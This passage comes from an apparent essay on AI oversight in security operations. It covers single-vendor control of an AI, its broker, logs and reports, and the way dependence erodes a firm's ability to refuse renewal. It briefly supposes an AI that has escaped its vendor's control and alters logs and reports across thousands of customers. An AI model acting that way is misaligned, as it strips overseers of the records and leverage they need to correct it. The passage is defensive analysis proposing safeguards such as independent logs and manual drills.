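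Control can also be divided in name only, as when one vendor supplies the AI, the broker, the log store and the quarterly report that recommends renewal. An intruder in the vendor's systems, or an AI that had escaped the vendor's control there, might be able to change all four for thousands of customers. A customer could run the broker itself and keep its logs with another provider, but a small business may have nobody who can do this.

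Dependence on the AI can make its access permanent even if nobody breaks a rule. After two years of automatic containment, the firm may have let its night analyst go, and the remaining staff may never have isolated a server by hand. The manager could still refuse to renew the AI's permissions, but then nobody could do its work. To keep refusal workable, the firm would have to switch the AI off for a few rehearsed attacks each year and have its staff contain the intruder themselves.
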